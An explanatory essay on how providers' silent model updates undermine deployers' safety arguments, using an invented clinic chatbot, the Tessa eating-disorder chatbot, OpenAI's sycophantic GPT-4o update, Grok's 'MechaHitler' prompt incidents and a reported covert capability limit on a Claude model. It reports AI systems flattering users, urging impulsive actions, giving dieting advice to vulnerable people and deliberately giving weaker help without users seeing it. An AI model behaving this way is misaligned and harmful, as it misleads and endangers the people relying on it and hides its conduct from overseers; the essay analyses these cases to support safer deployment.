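# How providers' model updates undermine deployers' safety arguments

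## What does a deployer's safety argument assume about the model?

Many organisations run products on AI models that another company trains and hosts. When a patient writes to a clinic's chatbot, for example, the clinic's software usually sends the message to a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose model generates the reply. The company that trains or serves the model, and can change it, is the provider. The organisation that builds or runs the product, and is responsible for its safety, is the deployer. The deployer avoids the cost of building a model, but has to vouch for the behaviour of one that the provider can change.

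Engineers in rail, aerospace and defence have long used a safety case, or safety argument, to vouch for a system. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, writes that its purpose is to communicate a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. After disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash, European regulators relied less on compliance with fixed codes and more on operators making that argument themselves. The context matters as much as the system. For example, Kelly notes that nobody could argue that a house brick is safe without knowing what people will do with it.

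A safety argument has a few standard parts, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines for AI. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this chatbot rarely gives dangerous advice". Evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and Kelly found it the most neglected part. He had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of analysis and almost no explanation of why the analysis showed that the system was safe. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a guide to a widely used notation for drawing such arguments, defines an assumption as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning that the writer needs it to be true but offers no proof.

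A deployer's safety argument assumes that the system in service is the one the engineers tested. Older industries take this for granted. Kelly wants every safety case to make clear which version of the system it covers, which is easy for aircraft software because the maker freezes it after certification. Lee and colleagues point out that an application built on someone else's language model has no guarantee of a fixed version, because the model can change outside the application owner's control, sometimes without notice, and old test results then no longer describe it.

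A deployer could build its safety argument on a provider's safety case for the model, but developers of the most capable models do not currently supply one, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and concludes that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component. It studies a risk chosen partly because Google DeepMind had published an argument about it that could be used in place of the missing safety case. Without one from the provider, most deployers test the model themselves, through the same interface their product uses.

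### How an update can be silent

If the deployer heard about every change in useful detail, it could repair its argument each time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change in behaviour or in the system that no disclosure links to a named version and an effective date. An undisclosed new safety filter or rule for routing requests counts even if the model itself does not change.

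An update can be silent for a deployer in three ways. The provider may announce nothing. It may announce a new version with only a date and a line about "improved quality", which doesn't tell the deployer how answers to its own users will change. Or it may send an informative notice to the wrong recipient, such as the cloud company that resells the model, a contractor who built the product and left, or an inbox that nobody reads. Abraham and Bucknall's definition concerns public disclosure, so an uninformative or misdirected notice can satisfy it without supporting the deployer's safety argument.

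### An invented example: the clinic chatbot

In this invented example, a clinic uses a chatbot to answer patients' messages. The chatbot runs on a provider's model with a system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the patient's text. Some conversations are urgent, such as those about chest pain, an overdose or a feverish baby. The clinic claims that its chatbot gives unsafe advice in at most 1 in 1,000 urgent conversations. As evidence, staff ran 3,000 independent urgent test conversations, and clinicians read all the replies and found no unsafe advice.

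A clean test does not prove a failure rate of zero, so the clinic needs some probability to get from the evidence to the claim. Suppose the chatbot fails in a fraction p of urgent conversations. A single test conversation then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

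(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000 the bound is 1 in 1,000, exactly what the clinic claims. If the true rate were 1 in 500, 3,000 replies in a row would all be safe only about once in 400 attempts. A single unsafe reply would have raised the bound to about 1 in 630, and the test would not have supported the claim.

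Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 means that some patients get bad advice, so the clinic adds two safeguards. The first is an output filter that checks each reply before the patient sees it. Staff tuned it on unsafe replies they had elicited from the same model during development, and it holds back anything with similar wording, such as "you can safely wait until morning". The second is a nurse who reads the conversations the filter flags and corrects the reply. The 3,000 test conversations ran with the filter off, so the bound applies to the model's unfiltered replies and doesn't include any reduction in risk from the safeguards.

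Both safeguards, the filter and the nurse, also depend on the model. If the model gives unsafe advice in at most 1 in 1,000 urgent conversations, the filter catches 90% of it, and the nurse corrects every reply the filter catches, then unsafe advice reaches patients in at most 1 in 10,000. A new version may give the same bad advice in longer, gentler sentences that the filter does not match, and the nurse never sees a conversation that the filter lets through. If an update doubles the model's failure rate to 1 in 500 and halves the filter's catch rate to 45%, unsafe advice reaches patients in about 1 in 900 urgent conversations, eleven times as often as before.

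Written out, the clinic's assumptions about the model come to a longer list than the clinic would probably expect:

1. The model that patients reach is the one that staff tested, together with whatever the provider puts around it (hidden instructions, filters, routing).
2. The provider served a single version throughout the test. If it switched halfway, the clinic has 1,500 clean conversations on the current version and a bound of 1 in 500.
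3. The version stays the same for as long as the clinic relies on the claim.
4. The model treats test traffic and patients alike, at busy hours as well as quiet ones.
5. Passing one test conversation does not make passing another more likely, beyond what the overall rate implies. If the 3,000 conversations were really 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model handles all ten wordings the same way, the evidence is closer to 300 conversations and the bound to 1 in 100.
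6. The model follows the clinic's system prompt as it did in the test. Staff revised those instructions until they worked on one version.
7. The model's replies lead patients into the sort of conversation that the test covered. A patient's second message depends on the first reply, so a version that asks fewer questions produces conversations nobody tried.
8. Unsafe advice from this model is recognisable to the clinicians who mark the test and to the nurse. A fluent answer that leaves out one warning is easier to miss than a blatant error.
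9. Unsafe replies keep the wording that the filter catches.
10. Harmless replies seldom trigger the filter, so the nurse can read everything it flags.
11. The model's failures, the filter's misses and the nurse's oversights do not all rise together.

The clinic also makes assumptions about its patients, chiefly that their urgent messages resemble the test messages, but no provider can change those. The most important assumption about the model is that the version and everything around it are unchanged, because then the clinic's findings about wording, instructions and false alarms still apply. If they have changed, the clinic needs to recheck every finding. Its safety claim may still be true, and the new version may even be safer, but the clinic hasn't measured the new version. How much of the old measurement it can reuse is a separate problem.

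The clinic also can't easily confirm that the model has stayed the same. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found none that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served is the one in its safety documentation. A dated model name helps less than it seems to, because it fixes the public identifier but not the configuration behind it (*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, 2026).

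### The Tessa chatbot

The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a non-profit, had a problem similar to the clinic's with much simpler software. NEDA deployed a chatbot called Tessa, and the provider was X2AI, a mental-health chatbot company later renamed Cass.

The chatbot Tessa began as research. A team of psychologists had an online course that lowered the risk of eating disorders, but it needed human moderators who spent over 45 minutes with participants, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The team turned the course into an introduction and eight chat sessions. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how they wrote the replies in advance, let 2,409 people use the program, and read the transcripts at least once a month. In one exchange, the chatbot asked for a healthy-eating goal,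 the user answered "Don't eat", and the chatbot told the user to "pat yourself on the back". After many rewrites, the reviewers read another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only minor errors. They still advised regular transcript review, even for a "finalized" program, because any change could introduce a fault, as when a system-wide reminder message broke the unsubscribe function.

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) then reported a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 352 of them access to Tessa, put the other 348 on a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months. Concern about weight and shape fell about a fifth of a standard deviation further in the Tessa group. At six months, the odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, 95%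 confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The groups did not differ in depression or anxiety. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist who advised NEDA on research, told MDedge that the design was very preliminary, since comparison with a waiting list cannot show whether Tessa does better than some other help.

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, later gave the safety argument to The Register (*Eating disorder non-profit NEDA pulls chatbot for bad advice*, 2023). She said the study of 700 participants had "proved the system to be helpful and safe" and that NEDA would not have launched Tessa without it.

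The trial is decent evidence for "helpful" but weaker evidence for "safe", because none of the outcomes above measures how often Tessa gave harmful replies. Tessa avoided giving diet tips mostly because it could send only prewritten sentences. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by design it could not go off the rails. NEDA's argument therefore depended on every reply coming from the script, an assumption the trial had never needed to examine.

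Cass made that assumption false later in 2022. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) quotes Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, as saying that a "systems upgrade" had brought an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose its own answers. Thompson said that NEDA did not know about the change and believed the original closed system was still running, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023).

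There were early signs of trouble, although it is hard to tell what they indicated. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to swap "unhealthy" snacks for fruit. Rauws attributes that reply to pre-written text, not generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that NEDA reported a bad answer from the generative feature early in 2023 and that Cass dealt with it right away. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means. If Rauws is right, somebody at NEDA had seen the new feature's output months before the scandal, but no one there concluded that the program had changed.

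The scandal broke over the Memorial Day weekend at the end of May 2023, after news that NEDA was closing its human-staffed helpline had drawn people to its chatbot, Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. According to Maxwell in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023), NEDA officials first called her account a lie in a post, then deleted it after she sent screenshots. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, got similar advice from Tessa. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

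Cass counted about 25 harmful messages among the 25,000 that users and Tessa exchanged that weekend, Thompson said in The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That rate of 1 in 1,000 happens to match the invented clinic's figure, but it is per message. A conversation contains many messages, and the total includes the users' own, so the share of conversations with harmful advice was probably a good deal higher. But many visitors were testing Tessa with questions about weight loss, which ordinary users may have asked less often. Thompson added that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint of October 2022.

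At first, nobody outside Cass seems to have understood what had happened. Fitzsimmons-Craft told WIRED (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023) that she did not know how weight-loss advice had got into the chatbot. When The Wall Street Journal first asked Rauws whether Cass had added AI to Tessa, he said that some of the company's chatbots had generative features, but not whether Tessa was one of them. He confirmed the upgrade about a week later.

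NEDA had a contract with Cass, though it was not paying for the service. Rauws says that the change was part of that contract and that Cass acted within the terms. Thompson says that Cass never told NEDA about the change, and that NEDA did not authorise it and would not have done so. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Rauws is talking about whether the contract allowed the change and Thompson mostly about whether NEDA was told. A customer can sign a contract that permits upgrades and never be told that one of them has turned a scripted program into one that writes its own answers.

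Tessa was not purely scripted, even in its original version. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, note that it used a proprietary algorithm to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative, and Chan and colleagues call their chatbot a hybrid. Sharp and colleagues also take its inappropriate replies as proof that it was not truly rule-based, but those replies are weak evidence. A fixed script can praise a user who has just written "I hate my appearance" because it cannot interpret the answer, and the team turned to the algorithm to fix that problem. Sharp and colleagues are more convincing when they warn that results for a rule-based chatbot may not carry over to an AI one or still hold after a software upgrade.

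The trial's findings are as true now as in 2021, but they apply only to the program it tested. The women in the study had talked to a chatbot that could only recite scripted replies. By May 2023, visitors to NEDA's website were talking to a different program under the same name. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, a 2026 evaluation of another chatbot, rightly cites the findings as showing that Tessa worked under controlled conditions. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 commentary, treats the suspension of a chatbot in 2023, evidently Tessa, as a sign that flaws can occur despite validation by randomised trials, although no trial had validated the version that failed. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the original researchers had revalidated all of its content.

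## What can change while the model's name stays the same?

A language model can change as much as Tessa did and keep its name. When the clinic's software sends a patient's message to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, it uses the provider's API, an interface through which one program calls another. The reply depends on the model, the instructions and filters around it, and the machines and software that run it. The provider can change any of these without renaming the model.

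### The layers of a hosted model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, and they determine how likely it is to produce each next word. Providers often keep training a model after releasing it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of launch, and Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases in nineteen months under the single name deepseek-chat. New weights can invalidate almost any assumption on the clinic's list. The version is no longer the same, and the retrained model may also follow the clinic's instructions less closely or phrase bad advice in words that the filter misses.

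The provider can also put its own system prompt before the clinic's. The clinic assumes that the model follows its instructions as it did in the test, but a new line in the provider's prompt can conflict with them. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company told its coding tool to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. If a provider put a similar rule before the clinic's instructions, the model could shorten a reply by leaving out the sentence about when to call an ambulance.

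Safety classifiers are separate models that screen requests and replies and can block them. Microsoft's Azure cloud, for example, filters content by default for GPT-5 models, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. A provider that tightened such a filter might block a patient's message about an overdose. The clinic's assumption that the same systems would surround the model in service as in the test would then be false. Its safety claim could still hold, because the claim is based on counting unsafe advice and a blocked conversation contains no advice.

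With routing, the provider passes a request to a different model. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that can switch a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic to GPT-5 or a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users otherwise had no obvious sign of the switch. The clinic assumes that one version answered all its test conversations. A router like this would be most likely to send urgent conversations to another model, perhaps one that handles them better, so the test would have measured a mixture of models. That mixture changes whenever the provider adjusts what counts as sensitive. Providers also use routing when they retire a model. DeepSeek did this in September 2026, when it directed requests for V4 Pro to the cheaper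 V4.1 Flash, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026).

Changes in numerical precision are less visible. Quantisation means storing each of a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and money but rounds every number. Two hosts can therefore serve the same published weights and get different replies. Rounding is most likely to matter where two options for the next word are almost equally likely, and one different word early on can change the rest of the reply. Most replies will be about as good as before, but the clinic's claim is about the worst 1 in 1,000, and it assumes that patients reach the same model that staff tested, with the same rounding.

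Serving software spreads requests over many machines, splits a large model across chips and uses the model's probabilities to pick each word. It also sets limits, such as how long the model may reason before it answers. Faults in this software can depend on traffic and hardware, so they could invalidate the clinic's assumption that the model behaves the same at busy and quiet hours.

Retrieval and tools let a model search the web or a database before it answers. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 gave bad answers to users who asked for its surname. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". The model's answer changed because the web had changed. If the clinic switched on a provider's search tool, its replies would depend partly on pages written after staff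 ran the test. Patients would then ask about whatever the search brought up, which undermines the assumption that the test covered the conversations they have.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out new weights for GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user wrote of having stopped taking medication and gone on a "spiritual awakening journey", ChatGPT answered "I am so proud of you". CNN reported this exchange, and the think tank The Future Society retells it in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*.

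OpenAI shapes such updates with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

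OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, and a trial that counts users' approval will tend to favour a model that flatters them. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the good test results and launched the update.

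By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began fully rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, people who chose GPT-4o got the old version, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it conceded that it had given too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future, with their known limitations, and to let behaviour problems block a launch.

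A sycophantic model would be dangerous in the clinic's product because patients with chest pain often hope to hear that it is nothing. The clinic's 3,000 test conversations would reveal the change only if staff reran them and enough of the imaginary patients pressed for reassurance.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Some users of Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers in August and early September 2025, although the company had not retrained the models. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three overlapping faults in its serving systems caused the decline.

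The longest-running fault was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. A user who reached a wrong server was also likely to reach it again with the next message.

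On 25 August, a faulty setting on Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some output. It gave high probability to words that rarely fit, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious errors. The problem lasted until 28 August for two of the larger models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4.

The remaining fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next word in 16-bit numbers, but the software that prepares the model for the chips converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different parts of the system could then identify different words as the most probable, and the system sometimes dropped the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic had patched one form of the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the patch, which had been hiding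 a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for some model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together), so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

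Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. It gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not reveal a single cause. When complaints spiked on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

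Anthropic does not report that the faults made answers unsafe, but a little arithmetic shows how such a fault could defeat the clinic's test. Suppose that correctly routed conversations are always safe and that misrouted ones contain unsafe advice 1 time in 20, a rate invented for the purpose. With 0.8% of conversations misrouted, the overall rate is

0.008 × 0.05 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

The clinic's claim of at most 1 in 1,000 is true at that point, and a run of 3,000 test conversations has about a 30% chance of coming out clean. With 16% misrouted, the rate becomes

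0.16 × 0.05 = 0.008, or 1 in 125

That is eight times the clinic's limit, with the same weights and the same name, and it lasts as long as the traffic stays that way. If the clinic repeated its test a week later, it would find nothing wrong.

### Grok's changing instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. Changes to Grok's system prompt caused at least three public embarrassments in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

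At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody altered the prompt again to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then kept talking about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement printed by VentureBeat, xAI said the edit had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change.

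At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code, rather than a rogue edit, brought a set of old instructions back into use. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers found the cause by removing instructions and testing what changed, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). They blamed lines telling Grok to "tell it like it is", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When Grok answered extremist posts, it matched their tone. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that xAI blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model.

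None of those instructions mentions Jews or Hitler, and a reviewer who read them in a list of changes might well have approved them. Anyone watching xAI's published prompts for changes would also have missed the line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct." xAI had published its prompt history since May but updated it by hand, and Willison found that the line appeared nowhere in it.

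### Incidents of 2026

Anthropic had another bad spring. Three changes to Claude Code, made between 4 March and 16 April 2026, led users to complain that the product had become less intelligent:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It told users through a notice in the product, but most stayed on the new default, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
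- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude carried on working with less and less record of why it had chosen to do so. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added the length limits that the clinic would have reason to fear. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of evaluations then included one on which the score fell by 3%, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

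The changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic had described the previous August's complaints in much the same way, although the causes were unrelated.

A user of OpenAI's coding product, Codex, reported being switched to another model without notice. On 12 February 2026, the subscriber noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering, according to the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). This is one person's report, but it fits OpenAI's stated policy. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers look for suspicious cybersecurity work and send risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at such work. Legitimate work can also trigger the classifiers. When OpenAI wrote that page, it was still adding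 on-screen notices to some versions of Codex, so it had disclosed the policy before every user could see when it was applied. The logs named the model that answered, so software that checked that field would have caught the switch.

In June, the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a document on the model's safety, said the model would deliberately give weaker help with requests related to building frontier AI models, without the user seeing this happen. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a backlash within hours. The card, as quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), listed the methods: changing the prompt, "steering vectors" (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and light fine-tuning, which adds a small set of trained weights. The same model name could therefore refer to different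 prompts and even different weights, depending on what the user asked.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A deployer can't tell from the overall percentage how much of its own traffic would be affected. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for nearly all the affected requests, Anthropic would have weakened the model for roughly 30% or more of their requests. They may well have been heavy users, which would lower the share.

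Anthropic reversed course the next day. It said invisible safeguards had let it launch quickly with few false alarms, while visible ones take longer to make robust because users can probe them, but it now called this "the wrong tradeoff". According to the announcement in Willison (2026), Anthropic would visibly send requests that trigger the safeguard to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason for any refusal. Anthropic had disclosed the original policy for a named model at launch, so it was not a silent update in Abraham and Bucknall's sense, but a deployer still could not have told a weakened answer from an ordinary poor one.

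### Which changes reach API customers?

The clinic avoids some of these problems because it calls its model through an API. Providers normally do not add their chatbots' system prompts to API requests. xAI's statements about May and July concern the Grok account on X, and OpenAI describes its April 2025 update and its emotional-topic router as changes to ChatGPT. Anthropic says that its Claude Code changes did not affect the API, but they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. A deployer that does not use the provider's chatbot can therefore still inherit the provider's instructions through a toolkit.

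Changes to a model's weights reach API customers whenever the name they call can move to a new version. Changes to precision and serving software also reach them, because every request passes through both. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 reached customers of its own API, but output corruption and the precision bug did not affect Claude on the Amazon and Google clouds. The routing error affected both clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Bedrock customers waited longer for the repair, which was still under way there when Anthropic published its account.

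Classifiers and routing can differ between the two channels even at one company. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers API models that the company rates as high or critical cybersecurity risks, and says their safeguards differ from those in Codex. Suspicious requests can lead to an error or a temporary loss of access to the model. If the deployer has not given each end user an identifier, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. An error is easier to detect than a substitute model, but a clinic whose chatbot stopped working because of one patient's messages would have a different safety problem. Retrieval and tools mostly affect API customers who have chosen to use them, while chatbot users get whatever the provider has switched on.

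Seven of the providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample ran both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version its chatbot used. A deployer therefore can't learn much about its own product by trying questions in the provider's chatbot.

### How far does behaviour move?

Providers' change logs give a rough idea of which kinds of update are common. The Future Society, a think tank, classified 143 updates by Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025. It judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm to society, and that only 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. (Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so they were probably calculated from a different total.) The larger figure is less alarming than it sounds because the think tank counted new features and wider availability as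 possible sources of risk. Its examples include Google's launch of a Gemini app for iPhones, which would change nothing for the clinic. Change logs also omit updates that the provider did not announce.

Researchers measure changes in behaviour by putting the same questions to two versions of a model. In the best-known comparison, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested GPT-4 in March and June 2023. The share of its generated code that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026).

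The June version may have programmed as well as the March one and only formatted its answers differently. Code that runs "exactly as returned" has to arrive with nothing around it. If a model starts to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use for display, the code fails the test even when every line is correct. This is a convincing reply to people who thought GPT-4 was getting stupider. It is less reassuring for a deployer whose software feeds the model's output straight into another program, because that program breaks whether the code or the formatting has changed for the worse. The clinic's filter, which matches wording, has the same weakness.

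Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, studied the detection of toxic comments, a task closer to the clinic's filter. They used five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023, treated each pair as a possible update, and tested four prompts on 1,000 general comments and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. The best prompt for one version was often not the best for the next. When OpenAI moved the name gpt-3.5-turbo from its March 2023 version to its June version, accuracy on the general comments dropped by 9.6 points with a plain instruction and rose by 5.1 points with an instruction that included two examples.

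These models are long obsolete, and the accuracy figures for the general comments need careful reading because only 41 of the 1,000 comments were toxic. A program that called everything harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination of model and prompt in the study. The results for individual cases are more useful. Across all updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. Confidence in the old answer gave little protection. In 63.8% of these regressions, the models gave the same answer all 20 times the researchers asked. On GitHub, toxic discussions, which a moderator would most want to catch, made up only 42.5% of the sample but 90% of the regressions.

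A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. In 2024, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues found that an update can introduce negative flips even as overall performance improves, according to a summary by Chishti and colleagues. Ma and colleagues found at least one negative flip in 87.9% of the updates that raised accuracy.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a provider reports that accuracy on 1,000 test questions has risen from 90% to 92%. The results could look like this:

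| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new version corrects 70 of the old version's mistakes and makes 50 new ones, so total errors fall from 100 to 80. The score goes up, but 5% of all answers are newly wrong. The totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 80 negative flips (answers that were right and are now wrong), since all 80 of the new version's errors could be new. Finding the actual number requires comparing the two versions question by question.

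Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies publish safety comparisons between model versions. Google's document for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reports how refusal rates and safety scores changed from Gemini 3 Pro. These comparisons cover versions with different names, but there is less evidence about changes under a single name. Chishti and colleagues found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. An unannounced change to the model or ordinary randomness could explain the difference.

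Averages are also a poor guide to rare failures like the clinic's. If unsafe advice rose from 1 in 1,000 urgent conversations to 1 in 100, a safety score would fall by only 0.9 percentage points, even if the provider tested nothing but urgent conversations with patients.

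## Does fixing a version keep the argument valid, and for how long?

A deployer can avoid some of these changes by pinning, which means calling a snapshot by its own identifier instead of using an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a dated identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, can be pointed by the provider at a different snapshot. The clinic assumes that its version will stay the same for as long as it relies on its safety claim. Pinning is the usual way to make that true, but it works only until the provider withdraws the snapshot.

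### Aliases and snapshots

Google (2026) reports in its Gemini API change log that it moved the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A clinic that called this alias and finished its tests in April would have been running a model it had not tested after the May switch, without changing its own software. Before the switch, it would have been running a preview, a trial release that the provider may alter or withdraw at short notice.

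Some model names look specific but still behave like aliases. On 26 February, Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March. On that day, it pointed the name gemini-3-pro-preview at Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a deployer that had read the announcement and expected an error message would not have received one.

A date in a model's name suggests that the version is fixed, but an undated name may or may not be. Google Cloud lists gemini-2.0-flash as an alias for gemini-2.0-flash-001, and gemini-2.5-pro as an alias for itself. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* treats claude-opus-4-5 as the undated name of claude-opus-4-5-20251101, while newer models such as claude-opus-5-5 have no date in their names. The deployer has to read the documentation to find out whether a name is fixed.

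### What pinning leaves open

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other companies' models through its Foundry platform, says it fixes a model's weights and API once the model leaves preview and becomes generally available. It may still patch the software that runs the model to close security holes, but it says these patches don't affect outputs. During preview, the weights, the software and the API may all change.

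Even a provider that keeps this promise keeps constant only part of what the clinic tested. The promise doesn't cover safety classifiers, rules for rerouting risky requests and most of the serving software. In August 2025, faults at Anthropic corrupted answers from models whose weights hadn't changed, so a clinic that had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 by date could still have sent its patients answers containing stray Thai characters.

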